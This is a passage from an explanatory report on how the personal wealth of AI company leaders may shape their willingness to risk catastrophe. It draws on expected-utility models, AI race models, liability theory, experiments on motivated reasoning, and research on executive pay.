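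The result held up through several drafts. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) described an early version in which all 116 companies were overvalued. In a later working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev put the average overvaluation of the 135 companies at 50%.

But subtracting a third from every AI founder's fortune would be wrong. The average unicorn is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and a guarantee to recent investors costs the other owners less when those investors hold only a few percent of the company. The protections also normally disappear when a company goes public and preferred stock turns into common stock. Anthropic's offering price in November was 41% above the price in its last private round, so by then the private valuation was too low. Investor protections could make Brockman's stake worth noticeably less than $30 billion, but probably not as little as the $19 billion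 the study's average would suggest.

Investors also disagree about what the whole company is worth. *Anthropic*, an analyst's note by Rolfes (2026) for the research firm PitchBook, put the company's fair value at $180–290 billion in a pessimistic scenario and $1.15–1.65 trillion in an optimistic one. Each founder's stake could therefore have been worth between about $2.6 billion and $24 billion. By 3 December the company's market value was above even the optimistic range.

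Prices in private trades vary too widely to settle what a holding is worth. Forge found in one market report that shares typically sold for 13% below the last funding round's price, but a tenth sold at discounts of 80% or more, and another tenth at premiums of at least 84%.

### Turning paper wealth into money

Even an accurate market price isn't enough to work out how much cash an owner could get. Amodei had $28.7 billion of stock on 3 December, but he can't sell any of it until at least May 2027. If he could sell it all at that day's price and paid 35% in tax, he would keep about $18.7 billion. He almost certainly couldn't get that price if his co-founders sold too, because the seven of them own about one and a half times as many shares as were sold in Anthropic's record-breaking offering.

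Altman's stake in Helion is even harder to value, because the company has no revenue. Its $15.5 billion valuation comes from a June 2026 funding round in which investors bought only about 3% of the company. That price is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for Altman's 30%, which would be worth very little if fusion failed.

Loans can also make the rich lists misleading. Suppose an executive owns $3 billion of stock in a listed company and has borrowed $1 billion against all of it. Forbes would put her wealth at $2 billion, while Bloomberg would leave the shares out. Both would make her seem less exposed to the company, but a 10% fall in the share price would still cost her $300 million, the same as without the loan. Because that loss is 15% of her net worth after the debt, the loan gives her more reason to worry about the share price. A better way to see how a decision might affect her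 is to start with all of her shares and consider the debt separately.

If she would owe 35% tax on any gain and eventually sells, a $300 million fall in the value of her holdings costs her $195 million after tax.

### How large an error to expect

FutureSearch (2026) deals with the uncertainty by publishing ranges for the fortunes of people in AI. Its best estimate for Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is $44 billion, and it gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between $36 billion and $56 billion. Forbes and Bloomberg would help their readers by publishing similar ranges.

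The margins below are rough judgments from the few cases that anyone can check.

| Source | Number of shares | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| Filing by a listed company | Within 2%, if the reader includes every class of stock and leaves out unearned awards | Accurate on the day, but may change by 10% or more within a week |
| Sworn testimony about a private company | Within 5% | Up to a third too high, and possibly months out of date |
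| Company statement about its owners | Within 5% on the stated date | The same problems as for testimony |
| Rich list, mostly listed stock | Within 10% | Within 10% on the day |
| Rich list, undisclosed private stake | 10–50% too high or too low | The same, plus any error in the company's valuation |
| Leak about a planned grant | Unreliable | Unreliable, and the person may never receive it |

A figure that is off by 50% is often still good enough to show whether a leader has a serious conflict of interest. If Amodei had owned $8 billion of Anthropic stock in May, as Bloomberg estimated, a 5% fall would have cost him $400 million. He actually owned $14.2 billion, so it would have cost him $710 million. Either would be a serious conflict of interest. Having no figure at all is a bigger problem. There was none for Brockman before the trial, and there is still none for Demis Hassabis, Mustafa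 Suleyman or Alexandr Wang.

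## Would a very rich person rationally risk ruin for more wealth?

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the executive who released the model. Someone with $20 billion can already buy almost anything, so more money seems a weak reason to take that risk. Under one common assumption about how people value money, such a person would accept a 5% risk of death to double their fortune, but under another they would accept at most about 1 in 400,000. A selfish executive has better reasons to gamble if rivals will go ahead anyway, if the disaster would mostly hurt other people, or if the prize is something other than money.

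### The highest risk worth taking

Economists usually analyse gambles with expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Most people have diminishing marginal utility of money, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Suppose an executive has wealth W. If she releases a model and it goes well, she will have g times as much, but with probability p the model kills her along with everyone else. Releasing it is worth (1 − p) × u(gW) + p × u(death) to her, and holding it back is worth u(W). Her highest acceptable risk, p*, makes the two equal:

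p* = [u(gW) − u(W)] / [u(gW) − u(death)]

The top of the fraction is what she gains if all goes well. The bottom is everything she would then have to lose.

Let W be $20 billion and g be 2. The formula also needs a value for death, so suppose dying would be as bad for her as having only $100,000 to live on for the rest of her life. If every dollar were worth the same to her, she would accept a risk of almost exactly 50%.

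With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, so going from $20 billion to $40 billion is worth as much to her as going from $100,000 to $200,000. There are about 18.6 doublings between $100,000, where ruin would leave her, and $40 billion. Success would gain her only the last of these, so p*, the highest probability of ruin she would accept, is 1 in 18.6, or about 5.4%.

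Now suppose her utility is 1 − 100,000/W, where W is her wealth in dollars, and 0 if she dies. It approaches 1 as she gets richer but never exceeds it. At $20 billion, her utility is already 0.999995, and doubling her wealth would add only 0.0000025. She would therefore accept at most about a 1 in 400,000 risk of death for that gain.

Releasing one model rarely doubles anyone's fortune. In the report's usual example, a three-month delay costs a founder 5% of her $20 billion stake, so she would choose between keeping $19 billion for certain by delaying and keeping $20 billion with some risk of death by not delaying. She would accept a risk of at most about 1 in 240 with logarithmic utility, and about 1 in 3.8 million with the other utility function.

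### An assumption nobody can check

These cases differ only in relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as wealth grows. When wealth doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much at a level of 1, which is logarithmic utility, and a quarter as much at a level of 2. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of death at several levels, for an executive who keeps her whole fortune and for one who gives away 80% of it whatever happens.

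| Relative risk aversion | Keeps everything ($20 billion or $40 billion) | Gives away 80% (keeps $4 billion or $8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 680 |
| 2 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

Economists don't agree on the right level of risk aversion even for ordinary people. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they found an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk, uses values from 0.7 to 2 and warns that applying this kind of utility function to existential risk is "uncharted territory".

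Nobody has measured how people with $20 billion trade money against the risk of death, but their everyday behaviour offers a weak test. With relative risk aversion of 2, the executive should be willing to pay $3.3 billion to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is roughly the risk of a long drive. Billionaires ski and fly in helicopters, so a value of 2 looks too high for most of them, although people are bad at judging tiny probabilities. A value of 1 seems too low, because it implies that the executive would accept a 1 in 19 chance of death for another $20 billion, and few people that rich would.

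The true value may be in between, perhaps near 1.5. At that value, an executive who released a model with a 5% chance of killing her would be taking about 75 times the risk that the money could justify. A mistaken belief that the model was safe would explain her decision better than greed would.

### Giving away 80%

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. The table's last column suggests that giving away this much makes an executive more willing to gamble. She stands to gain one-fifth as many dollars, but each is worth more to her because she has fewer. With relative risk aversion of 2, each dollar is worth 25 times as much, so the risk she will accept rises fivefold. With logarithmic utility, the smaller gain and the higher value per dollar cancel out, and the risk she will accept rises only slightly, because she has less to lose by dying.

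This holds only for someone who cares about her own consumption, and nobody needs $4 billion for that. Suppose instead that she cares only about saving lives, and that the charities she funds save one life per $5,000. Doubling her fortune would add $16 billion to her gifts, enough to save 3.2 million people. The catastrophe would kill more than 8 billion. Counting each life equally, she should accept a risk of at most about 1 in 2,500, and a much smaller one if she also cares about future generations.

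She would therefore be far more cautious than a selfish person with logarithmic utility, but less cautious than a selfish person with relative risk aversion of 2, who is already rich enough and very afraid of dying. Keeping a pledge is useful evidence that someone cares about other people, but a pledge does little to restrain someone who doesn't.

### When a whole society takes the gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the main example, which uses illustrative rates, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. The only decision is how long to keep using the AI.

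The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they spend. The average American spends about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or about six years' spending. As people get richer, they should care more about surviving and less about growth. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should stop risking lives for growth once a year of life is worth ten years' spending.

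| Relative risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society should keep using the AI until consumption reaches 55 times its original level. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever level of risk aversion it has. So a small disagreement about the danger can matter even more than a disagreement about the value of money.

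One can also apply Jones's utility functions to the executive. An average American offered double the spending for life should accept about a 10% risk of death with logarithmic utility, or 8% with relative risk aversion of 2. For someone spending $600 million a year, the risks are about 4% and 1 in 210,000. The two assumptions give similar results for the people economists can study, but results that differ by a factor of about 9,000 for a billionaire.

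Jones also notes that rich people should be less willing than poor people to take such gambles. So if an AI executive is more willing than the public to accept a risk of extinction, what the money would buy is unlikely to be the reason.

A longer life could be a better reason to risk ruin than more wealth. In Jones's model, with relative risk aversion of 2, the highest one-time extinction risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence could extend the average remaining life of people now alive from about 40 years to 1,400. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

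That figure compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's more detailed models, waiting is often better, usually for a few years at most, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. For someone with 40 years left on average, a three-month delay carries about a 0.6% chance of dying before the cure arrives. The delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. Wanting to live until the cure arrives may be a powerful motive for an executive, but an employee with no shares would have it too, so equity doesn't create it.

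### Rivals who would go ahead anyway

In the example so far, the executive could avoid the catastrophe by holding her model back. If other companies will release similar models whatever she does, only the risk she adds should affect a selfish decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that rivals cause a catastrophe, and her release would raise the total to 22%. In the cases where she would otherwise have survived, her release adds a 2.5% chance of death (2 in 80). With logarithmic utility, she would accept that risk to double her fortune, though she would refuse a 22% risk if she were the only developer.

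*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

Unlike ordinary gamblers, the teams also care who wins. A team's "enmity", e, is how much worse off it is when a rival succeeds instead. If e is 0, the team is just as happy for a rival to win, while if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

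Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes disaster likelier if it does win. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1, the results are:

- Two teams with enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%.
- Five such teams choose one-fifth, and the risk is 80%.
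- If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

Personal wealth contributes little to enmity. Suppose our executive will have $40 billion if her company wins and $10 billion if a rival does. With logarithmic utility, her enmity is only about 0.11, and even five teams led by people like her would choose full safety. In this model, a race becomes dangerous only if leaders badly want to win for some other reason, or think a rival's victory would be terrible for the world. Owning part of a rival, as Google owns part of Anthropic, should reduce enmity, though only slightly for someone already very rich.

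Later models differ on whether a larger danger would stop the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. If a rival's failure would ruin a company as surely as its own, the loss from a catastrophe is the same whether the company deploys first or second, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the choice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms race endlessly when the risk is low but not when it is high enough. In their model, each of two firms can see the other's progress and slow down in response, so one firm's restraint can keep both safe. In Tan's model, a rival will deploy anyway. The disagreement is over whether a company that waits can expect its competitors to wait too.

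This also affects whether companies should reveal how capable their models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only encourages it to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Their assumptions look closer to today's AI industry, in which companies release models every few weeks and watch each other closely.

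Even so, one company has limited influence alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model with three developers. In it, racing companies get from automated coding to AI better than any human scientist in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research speed, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down too, but not to the same pace.

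A leader could therefore want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of new capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. On 29 September their companies, along with Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord does not limit the speed of development.

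### Disasters that the owner survives

Most plausible disasters would not kill the executive, and even a very cautious person may take a large risk if she would still have a fortune afterward. Suppose the model destroys her company but leaves her alive with $1 billion in other assets. With logarithmic utility, she would accept a 19% chance of disaster to double her $20 billion. With relative risk aversion of 2, she would accept a 2.6% chance, about 10,000 times what she would accept if the disaster were certain to kill her.

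None of this includes the harm to anyone else. The law tries to make companies account for that harm by requiring them to pay damages, but nobody can pay more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 liability as if it were only $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe, because the company can't lose more than $100 million.

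Frontier AI companies can pay for most ordinary accidents. But suppose a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed 10 million people. Jones uses a typical American figure of $10 million a life, which would put the harm at $100 trillion. Anthropic's market value on 3 December was $1.62 trillion, less than 2% of that. Limited liability protects shareholders' other assets from the company's debts, so the most Amodei could lose on his stock was $28.7 billion, or about 0.03% of the harm.

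Shavell considered several remedies, all of them imperfect:

- Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for expected harm through its premiums. But if insurers can't tell how careful it is, being insured may make it less careful.
- Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay the company's debts. That would put the executive's other $1 billion at risk, but it wouldn't come close to covering $100 trillion.
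- Governments can regulate safety directly, if they know enough to write good rules.
- The threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to pay for the harm they cause.

A company that owes damages only when it was careless can avoid liability by taking proper care. Shavell found that this rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than a rule that makes them pay for every accident. For AI, however, a court would have to decide what proper care was, and that may be as hard as the original threshold judgment.

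### Power and a place in history

The formula can include things other than money. If being the person who built superintelligence would make the executive's life 10% more valuable to her, she would accept about a 9% risk of death for it, even if she had no use for more money. Mountaineers and soldiers risk their lives for goals that pay little, so it wouldn't be strange for an AI executive to do the same.

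This motive doesn't weaken as a leader gets richer, and a leader can't remove it by giving stock away. It can apply even to Altman, who has almost no stake in OpenAI. It also raises enmity in the race model, because only one company can be first.

A leader who wants to be remembered has one reason to be cautious, because nobody would be left to remember them if humans went extinct, but that reason doesn't apply to a leader who simply wants to be in charge for the next few years.

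## Can a financial interest change what people believe about a danger?

A financial interest probably can change what people believe about a danger, though the evidence is stronger for loyalty than for money. In experiments, people who take one side of a dispute or a sale come to believe things that favour that side, and they still believe them even when researchers pay them to be accurate. The best example from outside the laboratory is a group of mortgage bankers who bought houses for themselves just before the 2008 crash.

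### How it differs from lying

An executive engaged in motivated reasoning believes what she says, unlike a liar. She might accept a reassuring test result at once but ask for the test to be run twice more if the result is alarming. Each decision seems sensible, so she may never notice that she has used two standards.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, because it happens gradually. They call this process "moral seduction". Threats of punishment work less well on such people than on liars, who know what they are hiding.

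Motivated reasoning could also keep a selfish executive from acting on the rational case for caution. If she would accept at most a 1 in 1,500 risk of death, she can only apply that limit to her own estimate of the risk. If the true risk is 5% but she has persuaded herself that it is 1 in 10,000, she will think releasing the model is prudent.

A leader's wish to survive gives her a reason to judge correctly whether a model is safe, but it also makes her hope that it is. Fear and money may therefore both lead her to believe that the model is safe. The cost of a delay is also immediate and certain, while a catastrophe may never happen.

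Researchers can tell lying from sincere bias by asking people for a private estimate and paying them for accuracy. A liar should give their real estimate to earn the money, while someone who believes the biased figure will repeat it.

### The motorcycle case

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested whether a financial interest changes what people believe in a series of experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness saw. Pairs of volunteers read the same 27 pages of evidence, with one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small reward for a close guess, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement.

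In the first version, in 1993, 80 undergraduates and 80 law students took part. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', almost half the $30,560 that the "judge" had awarded. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), which later reused the case, reports that the award figure actually came from an expert with litigation experience.

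A 1995 version of the experiment tested when the bias arises. Some volunteers learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their sides first were less likely to settle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. A leader who owns stock in an AI company is like the volunteers who knew their side first, because she has a stake before she reads any test results.

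Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then looked for a remedy by running the case with 98 MBA students, whose grades depended on how well they negotiated. Some students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Among them, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $4,676 above the defendants', compared with $21,783 among the other students, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

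An AI company could copy this exercise by making whoever approves a model write down the best case against releasing it, but it might not work as well as it did with students. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students from 12 law schools and found that listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of what was fair. They also cite a study in which a similar exercise failed with practising lawyers working on real cases. One explanation suggested in that study is that people with more invested in the outcome may be harder to correct, and an AI founder has far more invested than most lawyers.

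Attempts to repeat this kind of experiment have had mixed results. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reran the 1995 version in a computer laboratory. Volunteers who knew their side first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems to overstate their results.

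*Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) repeated a different experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and didn't reproduce its main findings. If anything, people's beliefs were biased in the opposite direction. The bias is therefore probably smaller than the early studies found, and it may not appear in every setting.

### Advisers to buyers and sellers

The motorcycle case gave people a side but didn't test whether more money makes the bias worse. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave the experimenter a valuation that nobody else would see.

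Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that. Even so, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by only $130,000, though on average they were $4.2 million below the professors.

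Some advisers received a flat fee of $9. Others earned more if the price suited their client, or hoped the client would reward them with future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations.

If that result holds for AI companies, working for one side biases people more than being paid by it does. Sam Altman's lack of direct stock would then do little to protect him from bias, and an Anthropic co-founder who gave away every share could still be biased in favour of the company they had built.

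But this was a weak test of the effect of money. The 56 advisers were split across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so the researchers could have detected only a large effect. Advisers whose pay depended on the price earned 50 cents for each $1 million. A seller's adviser would have earned only $3.90 more if the price had risen from $9.8 million to $17.6 million, which is too little to infer how a person would respond to $1 billion.

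In another experiment with 112 people, every adviser received the same flat fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million. Although 57% of the advisers bet they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, only 25% were.

Moore and his colleagues acknowledge that the advisers may simply have wanted to be consistent with what they had already told their clients. AI executives could feel the same pressure if they have already told investors when a model will be released.

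The same paper includes an experiment that comes closer to a threshold judgment. In it, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm read five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half imagined working for the company in each case, and half for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

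That is a modest difference, and the auditors' own valuations didn't differ significantly. But these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form stated that the study was about bias.

### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices fell, the securities lost much of their value. Many people suspected that the bankers had known this would happen. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested that suspicion in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

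They used public records to trace the property deals of 400 mid-level managers, most of them from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows what homeowners in each group did in 2005.

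| Group | Second homes bought or moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners | Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities managers | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Stock analysts | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Lawyers | 8.2 | 6.0 |

The managers bought more and sold less than either of the other groups. The difference was largest in 2005, and smaller in 2004 and 2006. It was also larger in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than around New York. Over the whole decade, the managers did significantly worse in their property dealings than the other groups.

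This is strong evidence against deliberate deception about the housing market as a whole. Employers don't pay people to buy second homes, so a banker who privately expected a crash had good reason not to buy one. "We should be asking if bankers themselves got caught up in the hype," Cheng said in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise "somewhat flimsy", because some people who had bet against the housing market also bought expensive houses. A rich person may want a mansion even if they expect its price to fall. Comparing the managers with analysts and lawyers partly addresses this objection, since those groups also like big houses. But the managers' incomes grew faster, by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts.

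Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers spent cautiously relative to their incomes, as people would if they expected their bonuses to stop. The managers also sold many of these homes in 2007–2009, which suggests that they hadn't planned for the bust. However, the records couldn't show whether they had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks.

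The study also can't establish that pay caused the optimism. Optimists may have been more likely to choose a career in mortgage securities, or the crash may have been hard for anyone to foresee. Managers at firms that sold the securities did particularly badly with their own homes. This may be because selling a product makes people believe in it, or because optimists are drawn to selling.

Even with these gaps, this study comes closer than any other here to the situation of an AI executive who might die in a disaster she caused. People who misjudge a risk usually harm others, but the mortgage managers misjudged a danger in their own field and lost their own money. Their losses were on houses, and the study doesn't show that anyone was ruined. It does suggest that expertise and a strong personal reason to be right aren't enough to prevent a costly mistake.

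### Surveys of AI insiders

People who work on AI are much more optimistic about it than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

Financial interest could explain this optimism, but experts also know more about AI, and the public may be too pessimistic. People who expect AI to do good are also more likely to make a career of it. Comparing company staff with outsiders would have the same problems. It could also hide a bias, because some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI, and their answers would make the staff average more cautious.

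A better survey would compare colleagues who do similar work but own different amounts of stock because of when they were hired. An engineer who joined Anthropic at its $183 billion valuation could easily have several times as much as one who joined at $965 billion. If the richer engineers consistently rated the same test results as less alarming, differences in knowledge would be a poor explanation, though early recruits may differ from later ones in other ways. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

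### Would the bias be larger or smaller at an AI company?

The stakes in the experiments were tiny. Larger stakes would make people want the profitable answer more, but would also give them more reason to be accurate, so the bias could grow or shrink. In one experiment that Stark and Milyavsky cite, students played prosecutors or defence lawyers, and an offer of €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling didn't reduce their bias. The mortgage managers had far more at stake, since the homes they bought cost about $760,000 on average.

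Most of the volunteers were students, but professionals show similar biases. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which doctors and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged rules on conflicts of interest. This is a reason to be wary when AI companies write their own safety frameworks.

Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants would have done better to accept the other side's last offer, and lawyers' experience made no difference. But these cases had failed to settle, so they probably involved unusually optimistic people.

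The experiments also had answers that could be checked, while a threshold judgment often has none. If a company approves a model that had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, it will probably see no disaster and conclude that it was right. Even lawyers may learn little from the verdicts they get. Babcock and colleagues suspected that people would need many disappointing verdicts before they blamed their own judgment instead of unfair judges. AI leaders get less feedback than lawyers do, which leaves more room for bias.

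AI companies make safety decisions in groups, so colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, but this helps less when nearly everyone in the group owns the same stock.

The sellers' advisers valued the company about 80% higher than the buyers' advisers did. If owning stock distorted a risk estimate by the same proportion, a leader who would otherwise estimate a 5% risk of catastrophe might estimate about 3%. Even at 3%, a purely selfish leader should still refuse to release the model. A bias of this size could tip a close decision, as it seems to have done for some of the auditors, but it wouldn't make an obviously dangerous model look safe. Bias may distort people's estimates of an unfamiliar risk more than their valuations of a company, but none of these experiments tested that.

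### Executives who call AI dangerous

Many AI leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, which one would not expect if wealth had blinded them to those dangers. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20%. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. His estimate didn't fall as his stake in Anthropic grew to many times its earlier value.

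This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But these statements can also help a company. They imply that its product is extremely powerful, which interests investors. They attract employees who care about safety, and they may encourage regulation that small competitors can't afford. The statements may still be sincere, because a person can believe something that is also useful to them, but they harm the speaker's interests less than one might think.

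They are also statements about AI in general, while a threshold judgment concerns one company's next model. A leader can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and that her own company is more careful than the others. The volunteers in the motorcycle case who knew about the bias made a similar exception for themselves. A more revealing test would show leaders the same worrying results twice, labeled once as their own company's and once as a rival's, and ask each time whether the model was safe to release.

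## What do studies of executive pay show about risk and safety?

Stock options lead chief executives to take somewhat more financial risk, according to the two studies that come closest to proving cause. The evidence on ordinary stock, which is most of what AI founders own, is mixed. In one study, chief executives with larger stakes did more to protect their companies' finances. In others, those with larger stakes were slower to recall faulty medical devices, and banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse in the 2008 crisis. None of this research measures a catastrophe that mostly hurts people outside the company.

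### Delta and vega

Economists describe an executive's incentives with two numbers. Delta is how much her wealth changes when the share price moves by 1%. Vega is how much it changes when the share price's annual volatility rises by a set amount, usually one percentage point.

Suppose a company's shares sell for $100. One executive owns a million shares, and another owns a million options to buy shares at $150 in three years. The company can follow a steady plan that leaves the price at $100, or rush out a product that is equally likely to take the price to $180 or $10.

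| | Executive with 1 million shares | Executive with 1 million options at $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan, price stays at $100 | $100 million | $0 |
| Gamble succeeds, price reaches $180 | $180 million | $30 million |
| Gamble fails, price falls to $10 | $10 million | $0 |
| Average result of the gamble | $95 million | $15 million |
| Delta today | $1 million | About $470,000 |
| Vega today | About zero | About $690,000 |

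(The option's delta and vega come from the standard Black–Scholes formula, with volatility of 40% and an interest rate of 4%.)

The gamble costs the stockholder $5 million on average, and is even less attractive if she dislikes risk. The option holder gets nothing from the steady plan, so the gamble can only help him.

Some options don't encourage gambling. If he could buy the shares at $10 instead of $150, his options would pay $90 million under the steady plan and an average of $85 million from the gamble, so gambling would lose him $5 million on average, the same as the stockholder. Elon Musk's options to buy SpaceX shares at $8.40 are similar because the shares sold for about $131 in early December. Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* described research suggesting that a large rise in the paper value of options can make executives much less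 willing to take risks.

New options increase both delta and vega. The extra vega rewards risk-taking, but the extra delta gives the executive more to lose, so which effect is stronger can't be predicted from theory alone.

### Option grants that grew by accident

Simply comparing companies can't show whether options cause risk-taking either. A board may choose to pay its chief executive in options because the company has many risky projects to pursue, and the company would then look riskier than others even if the options had no effect.

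*How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) avoids this problem by using the schedule on which boards award options. Many boards settle on a grant and repeat it for about two years. Under a "fixed-value" plan, the chief executive receives options worth the same amount each year until a new cycle begins, when the amount usually rises. Shue and Townsend used the length of each executive's last cycle to predict when the next would start. In the predicted years, the value of new options grew about 15% more than in other years. Because this difference came mainly from the schedule, the options would be the likely cause if companies also became riskier in those years.

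In their second test, Shue and Townsend compared chief executives on "fixed-number" and "fixed-value" option plans after share prices rose across whole industries, which no single executive could have caused. Under a fixed-number plan, the executive receives the same number of options each year, so the grant is worth more when the share price rises. If options were worth $1 million at a share price of $100, the same number granted at $144 would be worth $1.44 million. An executive on a fixed-value plan would still get $1 million.

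The data covered the chief executives of S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2010, with 3,692 yearly observations in the first test. The two tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8–4.2%, or from about 29% a year to 30% at a typical company. When a new cycle was due but option pay didn't grow, risk didn't change significantly, which is further evidence that the options caused the increase.

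Nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing. Debt makes a company's shares riskier without making its products more dangerous, so that half is weak evidence about safety. The effect on investment was too uncertain to show whether the executives also chose riskier projects. The overall effect looked about twice as large in finance and technology, where executives have more ways to take risks, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

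### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, criticised an earlier version of Shue and Townsend's work for assuming that boards set these plans without considering the consequences. They instead studied an event that boards hadn't anticipated. The US National Toxicology Program publishes a list of substances that cause cancer and sometimes adds a chemical that companies have used for years. Those companies then face possible lawsuits and new regulations.

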